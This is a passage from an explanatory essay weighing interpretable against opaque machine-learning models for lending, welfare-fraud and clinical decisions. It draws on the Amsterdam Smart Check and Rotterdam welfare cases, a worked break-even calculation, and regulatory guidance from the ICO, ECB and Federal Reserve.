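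The comparison put the readable models at a disadvantage. Everyone, including people with an opaque model, had seen how important each input was, so they could answer the second question without looking at the model's logic. Some people also misunderstood that question and named the input that mattered most for the particular pupil or house they were shown. Nobody had to find a fault in a model. Still, a bank that gives its loan officers a decision tree shouldn't assume they will read it correctly just because they can see all of it.

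### Fraud analysts and automation bias

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, to judge whether cases were risky. In each of the 3,735 reviews, the analyst saw a model's score, either alone or with an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP. The versions differ in how they treat missing inputs.

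None of the eight versions reliably made the analysts more accurate, but three made them clearly more confident. The one with the largest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, which would turn a 50% chance of giving that rating into a 61% chance. The professionals were no more accurate than the other participants, though most of the datasets were unrelated to fraud.

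Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Their results fit this but don't prove it, since an explanation could make analysts more confident in decisions they would have made anyway. The study tested explanations added afterwards, so it is only indirect evidence about models that people can read in full.

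### Developers and auditors

A result about how well people in one role catch a model's faults may not hold for people in another. A loan officer sees one case at a time and has minutes to decide, while a developer or auditor can study the whole model before anyone uses it. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on the accounts of 22 machine-learning practitioners to identify the roles that people in an organisation play in interpreting a model.

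In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues describe how experts inspected an EBM that predicts which patients leaving intensive care at a German hospital will return or die within three days. Two senior doctors and the model's developer agreed on what would count as a problem, went through the curves one by one, and removed those they thought unsound. The model had 80 curves for single inputs before the inspection, and the final version used 67 inputs. Its AUC was 0.681 before the inspection and 0.680 afterwards, compared with 0.665 for boosted trees. A measure that focuses on the few patients who did return fell from 0.130 to 0.119.

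The inspection was therefore practical and reduced measured accuracy only slightly. Its benefit is harder to establish. The team had no list of the model's true faults, so nobody knows how many of the deleted curves were wrong or how many faulty ones remained.

Technical training alone may not be enough. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) examined how data scientists use SHAP and the software that produces EBMs, by observing 11 at work and surveying 197. They tended to trust both tools too much. Compared with a data scientist working alone, the German team had the advantage of doctors who knew how patients are treated and criteria agreed in advance.

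Even a careful reader sees only what the training method has put into the model. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of fitting an additive model can produce equally accurate models with contradictory curves, and that models with very few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses EBMs partly because they can show a sudden jump in patients' risk at a particular test result, which smoother additive models can miss. A reviewer inspecting one of those smoother models would see a sensible curve and have no reason to suspect that a jump was missing.

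### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a readable model for an ethically loaded decision and then tested it thoroughly, so the city's records show what each kind of checking found. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

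When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to refer the application to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

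*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes Smart Check, an EBM that the newsroom studied with the city's cooperation. The model had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

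The city consulted a council of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. Their objections led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, which it had considered. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

### Bias before the launch

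In 2022 the city ran Smart Check on about a year of recent applications. Staff then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they did the opposite, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

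How biased the model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

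Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If two groups differ in the proportion of applications that really need investigating, a model generally can't treat them equally on every measure. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations.

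It did this by reweighting the training data, as Alcarva did with loan applications. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60% of non-Western applicants and 50% of Western ones. Giving each non-Western applicant a weight of 0.92 if there was a problem and 1.13 if not lowers that group's rate to 55%. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 raise the Western rate to 55%. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate inputs that are common among non-Western applicants with problems.

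After the reweighting, Smart Check wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But Smart Check had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the reweighting widened this gap. The city didn't know this because it hadn't looked at parents.

### The pilot

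In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to the investigators than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with the caseworkers' earlier record, and a change in who was applying could explain some of the difference between them.

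Chance may also explain some of the reversal. Suppose equal numbers of women and men applied during the pilot, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The same percentage difference would be fairly convincing with 400 wrongful flags instead of 200. The city would have needed a longer pilot to be sure, and the project manager wanted another 12 months.

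In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the Smart Check pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, because Smart Check had failed at both of its aims. But applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured these caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

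### Which faults the city found by reading

The table lists the main problems with Smart Check and how people found them.

| Problem | How people found it |
| --- | --- |
| Age and some other proposed inputs could introduce bias | Discussing the list of inputs |
| Bias against non-Western applicants and men | Comparing flags with rechecked cases, by group |
| Opposite bias in the pilot | Comparing flags with investigators' findings, by group |
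| More investigations, hardly more accurate | Counting flags and findings |
| Bias against parents | Lighthouse's own tests by group |
| Doubtful labels and unrepresentative training data | Examining how the city had assembled the data |

Only the first of these discoveries came from anything like inspection, and it required a list of inputs rather than a readable model. Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center reports that the city found a fault by reading the EBM's curves.

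The curves could not have revealed most of these problems. A reviewer might see from a curve that having several addresses raises an applicant's score, but the curve doesn't show how many non-Dutch applicants have several addresses, or how many of the people the model flags have done nothing wrong. To find that out, reviewers would need data about applicants' backgrounds and the results of investigations.

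Doubtful labels are even harder to spot. The city admitted that deciding which past cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective. If staff had judged the same mistake more harshly when a migrant made it, the model would have learned to repeat their judgement, and the resulting curve could still look sensible.

The training data posed a different problem. More than half of the past investigations in it carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose that half the training cases and 7% of real applications needed investigating, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. For an application exactly at the cutoff of 0.56,

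real odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have had to set the cutoff near 0.94. The true rate may not have been 7%, since that figure counts caseworkers' flags and not confirmed problems. But Lighthouse also concluded that the cutoff was too low, and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of investigations.

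A careful reader could have noticed this fault, because the EBM's baseline would have implied that about half of all applicants needed investigating. Anyone who knew the figure of 7% might have asked why. They could have asked the same question after looking at an opaque model's training records.

Lighthouse also found the reversal in bias hard to explain, even though it could inspect several versions of Smart Check and had results for each group at every stage. The cause may be who applied that summer or how investigators judged them, and neither appears in the model.

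Amsterdam also published a description of Smart Check that could have misled anyone who relied on it. The model's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. It still includes claims from before the pilot that the model identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry also lists measures against automation bias, including staff training and a second employee's check on every flagged application. These may have protected individual applicants, but an employee who sees one flag at a time can't tell that the model flags too many women.

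### Rotterdam's opaque model

Rotterdam used an opaque model on people already receiving welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a set of 500 boosted decision trees, which the city built with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. From 2017 to 2021, it ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients, and about 1,000 of the highest scorers faced investigation each year.

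Rotterdam found in its own evaluation that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so the model's choices would have been right roughly 32% of the time. The model was both inaccurate and hard to read, which shows that a deployer can infer little about a model's accuracy from its complexity.

Outsiders needed nearly two years to get the material to analyse Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse sent public records requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over its trained model. The city refused to release the training data. But it sent charts of each input as a web file, and the reporters found that the file's code contained the real records, without names. Rotterdam later confirmed that this was a mistake.

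The reporters then changed one fact at a time, a test a lender can run on any opaque model. They made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several facts together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

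These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong about them. Rotterdam withheld the record of who had broken the rules, so the reporters couldn't calculate error rates by group, though they later did in Amsterdam. They found the effects of language and gender in Rotterdam even though they couldn't read the model's trees, and they didn't need to read the curves to find the bias against parents in Amsterdam.

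Readability doesn't explain why the Rotterdam model ran for about four years and Smart Check for a few months. Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody used it. The city says it suspended the model after other internal checks found bias it couldn't remove. Amsterdam tested for bias before the launch and again during the pilot, and had agreed to cancel the model if it was biased, all of which it could have done with boosted trees.

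A readable model would still have helped in Rotterdam, because the inputs could be paired in 49,455 ways and the reporters could test only the combinations they thought of. Age was by far the most important input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The software for EBMs estimates a margin of error for each curve, so a reviewer could have seen that the predicted risk rose among the youngest recipients and that little evidence supported the rise.

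## When the weaker model is the safer choice

A deployer that chooses the weaker model accepts some extra errors every year in exchange for a better chance of finding a hidden fault. The deployer can estimate both and compare them.

### A break-even calculation

The yearly cost of the weaker model is

cost = N × c × d

where N is the number of decisions a year and c is the harm from an ordinary wrong decision. The extra error rate, d, is how much more often the weaker model is wrong at the cutoff the deployer uses. The benefit is

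benefit = p × H × [(1 − q₁) × T₁ − (1 − q₂) × T₂]

where p is the chance that a model has a serious hidden fault and H is the harm such a fault does each month. For the opaque model, q₁ is the chance of catching the fault before launch, and T₁ is the number of months it takes to find afterwards. For the inspectable model, q₂ and T₂ mean the same. The square brackets contain the average number of months of harm that inspection prevents when there is a fault.

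Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and measures harm in ordinary mistakes, so that c is 1. The inspectable model is wrong one percentage point more often, which costs 1,000 units a year. There is a 10% chance of a hidden fault, which would do 2,000 units of harm a month, perhaps by wrongly refusing 400 people who each suffer five times as much as from an ordinary mistake. The lender would catch 20% of faults in the opaque model before launch and take 12 months to find the others. With the inspectable model, it would catch 60% and take four months. The benefit is

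0.1 × 2,000 × (0.8 × 12 − 0.4 × 4) = 200 × 8 = 1,600

The inspectable model is therefore better by 600 units, and the lender breaks even at an extra error rate of 1.6 points. But the answer is fragile, and each of these changes reverses it:

| Change to the invented case | Cost | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Extra error rate of 5 points | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| Nobody inspects the model (q₂ = 0.2, T₂ = 12) | 1,000 | 0 |
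| Faults are half as likely (p = 0.05) | 1,000 | 800 |
| Outcomes expose faults quickly (T₁ = 2, T₂ = 1) | 1,000 | 240 |
| Good audits of the opaque model (q₁ = 0.5, T₁ = 6) | 1,000 | 280 |

The lender can measure d by running both models on the same recent cases. It can sometimes express the cost in money, as in the estimate of 15 to 20 basis points for company loans. To estimate q₁ and q₂, it could plant faults in copies of both models and see how many its reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20 in the inspectable model, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, but this hardly matters because the benefit stays between 1,440 and 1,760. The chance of a fault, p, matters much more, and nobody can measure it directly. The opaque model is better if p is below 6.25%, so a lender that can't tell whether p is 3% or 15% can't use this calculation to choose between the models.

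### The conditions for each choice

| | Inspectable model is safer | Opaque model is safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra error rate | Small | Large, as with most images |
| Outcomes | Arrive late, or past decisions distort them | Arrive quickly and reveal mistakes |
| People being judged | Change from year to year | Stay much the same |
| Staff | Have the time and knowledge to inspect the model | Have time only to process cases |
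| Faults | Staff can correct them once found | Lie in the labels or in who is missing from the data |
| Reasons | The deployer must give accurate ones | A published policy is enough |

Feedback matters more the longer the model stays in use. Over three years, the weaker model's extra errors add up to 3,000 units of harm, but a fault present at launch causes harm only until someone finds it. If outcomes expose the fault after 12 months, the benefit is still 1,600 and the opaque model is better. If outcomes never expose it, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, T₁ is 36 months and the benefit is 5,440.

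A changing population can create new faults, because a pattern that was true of last year's applicants may be false this year. If a new fault has a 10% chance of appearing each year, the benefit over three years is 4,800, which again exceeds the cost.

Finding a fault helps only if the deployer fixes it or withdraws the model. Suppose staff find 60% of faults before launch but can fix only half of those, which reduces q₂ to 0.3. If they also need eight months to find and fix the others, the benefit falls to 800.

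When the deployer has a duty to give reasons, explaining the opaque model adds to that model's cost. If the explanations cost the equivalent of 500 units a year, the break-even point rises from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points.

Padmanabhan and colleagues give similar advice for medicine. They recommend classical readable models as the primary choice when safety and regulation require transparency, but advise against them when the inputs interact in complicated ways. A hospital may well face both conditions at once, and then it needs to know how much weaker the readable model is.

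### Fazelpour's objection

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a trade-off between two properties of a model need not be a conflict between the values people associate with them. On this view, the calculation is often wrong to treat a gap in model accuracy as a loss of good decisions.

A weaker model can be the safer choice partly because the measurements used to compare models may be poor. A well-known health care model used predicted medical spending as a proxy for patients' needs, and spending was an especially unreliable guide to the needs of Black patients. A model that is one point better at predicting spending may be no better at finding the people who need care. Measures of interpretability can fail too. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree.

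The most accurate model may also not produce the most accurate decisions when people work with it. Fazelpour illustrates this in an earlier draft with a task that has two equally common types of case, such as two types of patient. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weaker model | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
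| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expert with stronger model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Expert with weaker model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The weaker model is worse by 0.05 on its own but better by 0.025 in a team, because it does well on the cases that the expert finds hard. This works only if someone can tell the types of cases apart and assign each case correctly. The advantage in the example doesn't depend on the weaker model being inspectable, since an opaque model could have the same strengths.

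An update may also improve a model's average accuracy while adding errors on cases where staff had rightly learned to trust it. A less accurate update that still behaves as they expect could lead to better decisions. Fazelpour uses these points to argue against London, who holds that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Even if London is right, using a less accurate model may be the best way to get accurate decisions.

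Fazelpour shows that a deployer should measure d on its staff's final decisions, using the outcome it actually cares about. This corrects the calculation but doesn't replace it, because the deployer still has to choose a model. The deployer also can't assume that a readable model will improve its staff's decisions. In the experiments with apartment prices, seeing the formula sometimes made people worse at correcting its errors.

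Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that a trade-off is genuine only if two goals can't both be met and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respects but neither is better in all. They think that considering a model's purpose carefully can sometimes settle the choice without moral judgement. This is true when an inspectable model is just as accurate and nobody needs the opaque one. In the invented case, though, c and H measure how bad it is to be wrongly refused a loan, so setting their values requires moral judgement before any calculation.

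### Duties and the people who bear the harm

Some duties limit which models can be considered. If the law requires a lender to give accurate reasons for refusing loans, the lender must rule out every model whose refusals it can't explain accurately and compare only the others.

When a duty is less strict, the calculation shows how much harm comes from honouring it. At an extra error rate of five points, the inspectable model causes 5,000 units of harm and prevents 1,600, so a lender that chooses it accepts a net loss of 3,400. If the lender refuses 30,000 people a year, it has to believe that an accurate reason is worth at least a ninth as much to each of them as avoiding an ordinary mistake. Some people would value an accurate reason more than that. But the harm falls on the 5,000 people who get a wrong decision, and many of them might prefer the right decision to a better explanation.

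The better model for the lender may also differ from the better model for its applicants, because a missed default costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant. If a hidden fault does 2,000 units of harm a month but only 200 of them fall on the lender, a lender that counts only its own losses will value inspection at 160 and choose the opaque model.

Total harm also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. Suppose the inspectable model's extra error rate is 1.8 points, which makes the opaque model better by 200 units. If the hidden fault would mainly hurt people whom other lenders already turn away, a deployer might count that harm 25% more heavily. The benefit of inspection then rises to 2,000 units, and the inspectable model is better. The weaker model's extra errors can also fall mostly on one group, so the deployer should do the calculation separately for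 each group it can identify and publish any weights it uses.

### Auditing the opaque model instead

A regulator that distrusts the lender's own calculation can require an inspectable model or audit an opaque one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these policies mathematically. In an audit, the regulator sees only a summary of the lender's model, such as a linear regression of its scores on a few inputs. The regulator can dictate what the summary must look like, but the lender controls everything the summary leaves out. If the regulator requires an inspectable model instead, the lender must use a linear model of those few inputs, which the regulator can read in full.

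Their result is simplest when both sides judge predictions by squared error on the same population. The restriction is then better for the regulator only if

average of (what the few inputs miss in the regulator's ideal model)² < average of (what the summary misses in the disagreement between regulator and lender)²

The left side is the accuracy lost by using a simple model, and the right side is the harm the audit can miss. The simple model is better when it loses little accuracy, or when the regulator and the lender want very different things and the audit can't detect the resulting harm.

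The choice of summary matters. In one of their examples, a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in a healthy economy and a bad one in a downturn. A summary based on past defaults would not show this, so a regulator worried about downturns should ask about home credit lines.

Blattner and colleagues trained boosted trees on data from more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 inputs. An unregulated lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple linear model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point, to about 3.5, and made its predictions considerably worse. An audit using a general-purpose summary narrowed the gap to 0.9 points, and one aimed at inputs related to group differences nearly eliminated it.

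This is strong evidence against forcing lenders to use a short linear model when the regulator knows which problem it wants to prevent. It is weaker evidence against inspectable models in general, because the comparison didn't include an additive model such as the EBM. A targeted audit also gives little protection against faults nobody suspects, and finding those faults is the main reason to read a model.

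### Options in between

A deployer can often do better than choosing one model for everything. This table compares three intermediate options with using either model alone in the original invented case. The figures for the intermediate options depend on additional invented assumptions.

| Option | Extra errors and review costs | Expected harm from hidden faults | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
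| Opaque model alone | 0 | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Inspectable model alone | 1,000 | 320 | 1,320 |
| Opaque model with constraints | 100 | 1,344 | 1,444 |
| Inspectable model defers hard cases to the opaque one | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Opaque model decides, inspectable model checks | 200 | 720 | 920 |

The constraints here, like the monotonic ones some lenders use, rule out 30% of possible faults and raise the error rate by 0.1 points. Developers can also improve a simple score within limits that keep it readable. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) reports that a score improved this way predicted falls substantially better than the one a hospital already used, though XGBoost did better still. A hospital that isn't ready to use XGBoost can still use the improved score.

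The table's deferral figures are based on the assumptions that the inspectable model decides the easiest 80% of cases with an extra error rate of 0.2 points, and that faults in either model affect all cases equally. In the kidney study, too, the readable rules lost almost no accuracy on the cases where both readable models agreed. Pollack and colleagues suggest that some of the cases their rules couldn't settle had patterns that XGBoost could use, which is a reason to defer cases to an opaque model as well as to people. But if the opaque model's fault affects only unusual applicants and the inspectable model defers all of them, that fault alone would do 1,920 units of expected harm, as much as if the opaque model had decided every case.

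Deployers can do something similar with language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes using signals from inside a model to predict when it is wrong and pass those cases on. It cites a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by routing questions according to uncertainty. This catches some ordinary errors, but a model can be confident in an answer that a hidden fault has made wrong. For example, if a model had learned the asthma pattern, its uncertainty would have given no reason to defer an asthmatic patient.

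Another option for text is to ask a language model several narrow questions and combine its answers using weights that people can read. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that this ranked cases slightly worse than asking the same question in different wordings, but let reviewers trace a mistake to a particular answer. The weights corrected a confident error in one example and caused one in another. Only five to seven of the ten weights reliably kept the same sign when the researchers resampled the data, so a reviewer should be cautious about interpreting any single weight.

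When an inspectable model serves as a check on a stronger one, it scores every case and staff review the cases where the two models disagree most. Under the table's assumptions, this raises q₁ to 0.4 and cuts T₁ to six months, and staff review 2,000 cases at a cost of 0.1 units each. The check can miss a fault that both models learn from the same training records, because their scores then agree.

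A deployer can also release the opaque model in stages. If it uses the model for a tenth of applicants and outcomes take a year to arrive, a fault harms only a tenth as many people before anyone can notice it. This helps less if the deployer needs to see a certain number of affected people, say 500, to recognise a fault, because a smaller release then takes longer but harms just as many. A pilot can also be too small to give a clear result, as Smart Check's may have been.

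### Published procedures

Some regulators publish procedures for choosing a model, though they don't use a break-even calculation. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, and its national AI institute, The Alan Turing Institute, produced the guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It has been under review since Britain changed its data law in June 2025.

In *Task 3*, on choosing a model, the ICO asks an organisation to start with the standards of its field and the possible effects on people. The organisation should then measure how well its existing system works and how easy it is to understand, so that it knows what a more complicated replacement would add. It should use an interpretable method where possible. It may use an opaque one only if it has thought through the risks in advance, has the staff and resources to manage them, and can explain the results well enough for the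 setting. It should also record how it reached the decision.

The ICO's advice also depends on the type of data. For data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, it recommends avoiding opaque models because they risk discrimination. For biological or physical data, it allows more complex models but wants organisations to weigh safety and performance heavily when the stakes are high. It treats unconventional data, such as a phone's location, like social data, and a lender that uses location must record what the location is supposed to show about the applicant. The distinction is a sensible starting point because past decisions often distort social data, but they distort medical records too, as the asthma case shows, so knowing the type of data is a poor substitute for asking how people produced it.

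The ICO accepts the opaque challenger models that many banks run. But if staff see a challenger's results while deciding cases, the organisation must document and explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

Bank supervisors expect more justification for complex models. The ECB (2025) expects machine-learning models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* reports that a later update keeps this expectation. A bank with two equally good models would therefore have to use the simpler one, much as Rudin proposes. Neither the ECB's announcement nor the ICO's procedure specifies how much better a complex model must be.

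The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, is looser. It states that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity but also depends on its assumptions and data. Where a bank can't easily check a model's theory, it can measure interpretability or compare the model with others. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. That standing matters for inspectable models too, because finding a fault prevents no harm unless someone fixes it. The guidance isn't enforceable and doesn't cover generative AI.

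Singapore's proposed guidelines for financial firms would also cover how they select algorithms, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms, urged the regulator not to make complexity a main factor in risk ratings, arguing that risk comes from how a firm uses a model, how much it relies on it and what the effects could be. Its members have an interest in lighter rules for complex models, but the break-even calculation partly supports their argument. A complex model that handles few cases and whose mistakes are soon discovered can be safer than a simple one that nobody checks. Complexity should still affect the rating because it makes faults harder to find before launch and slower to find afterwards.
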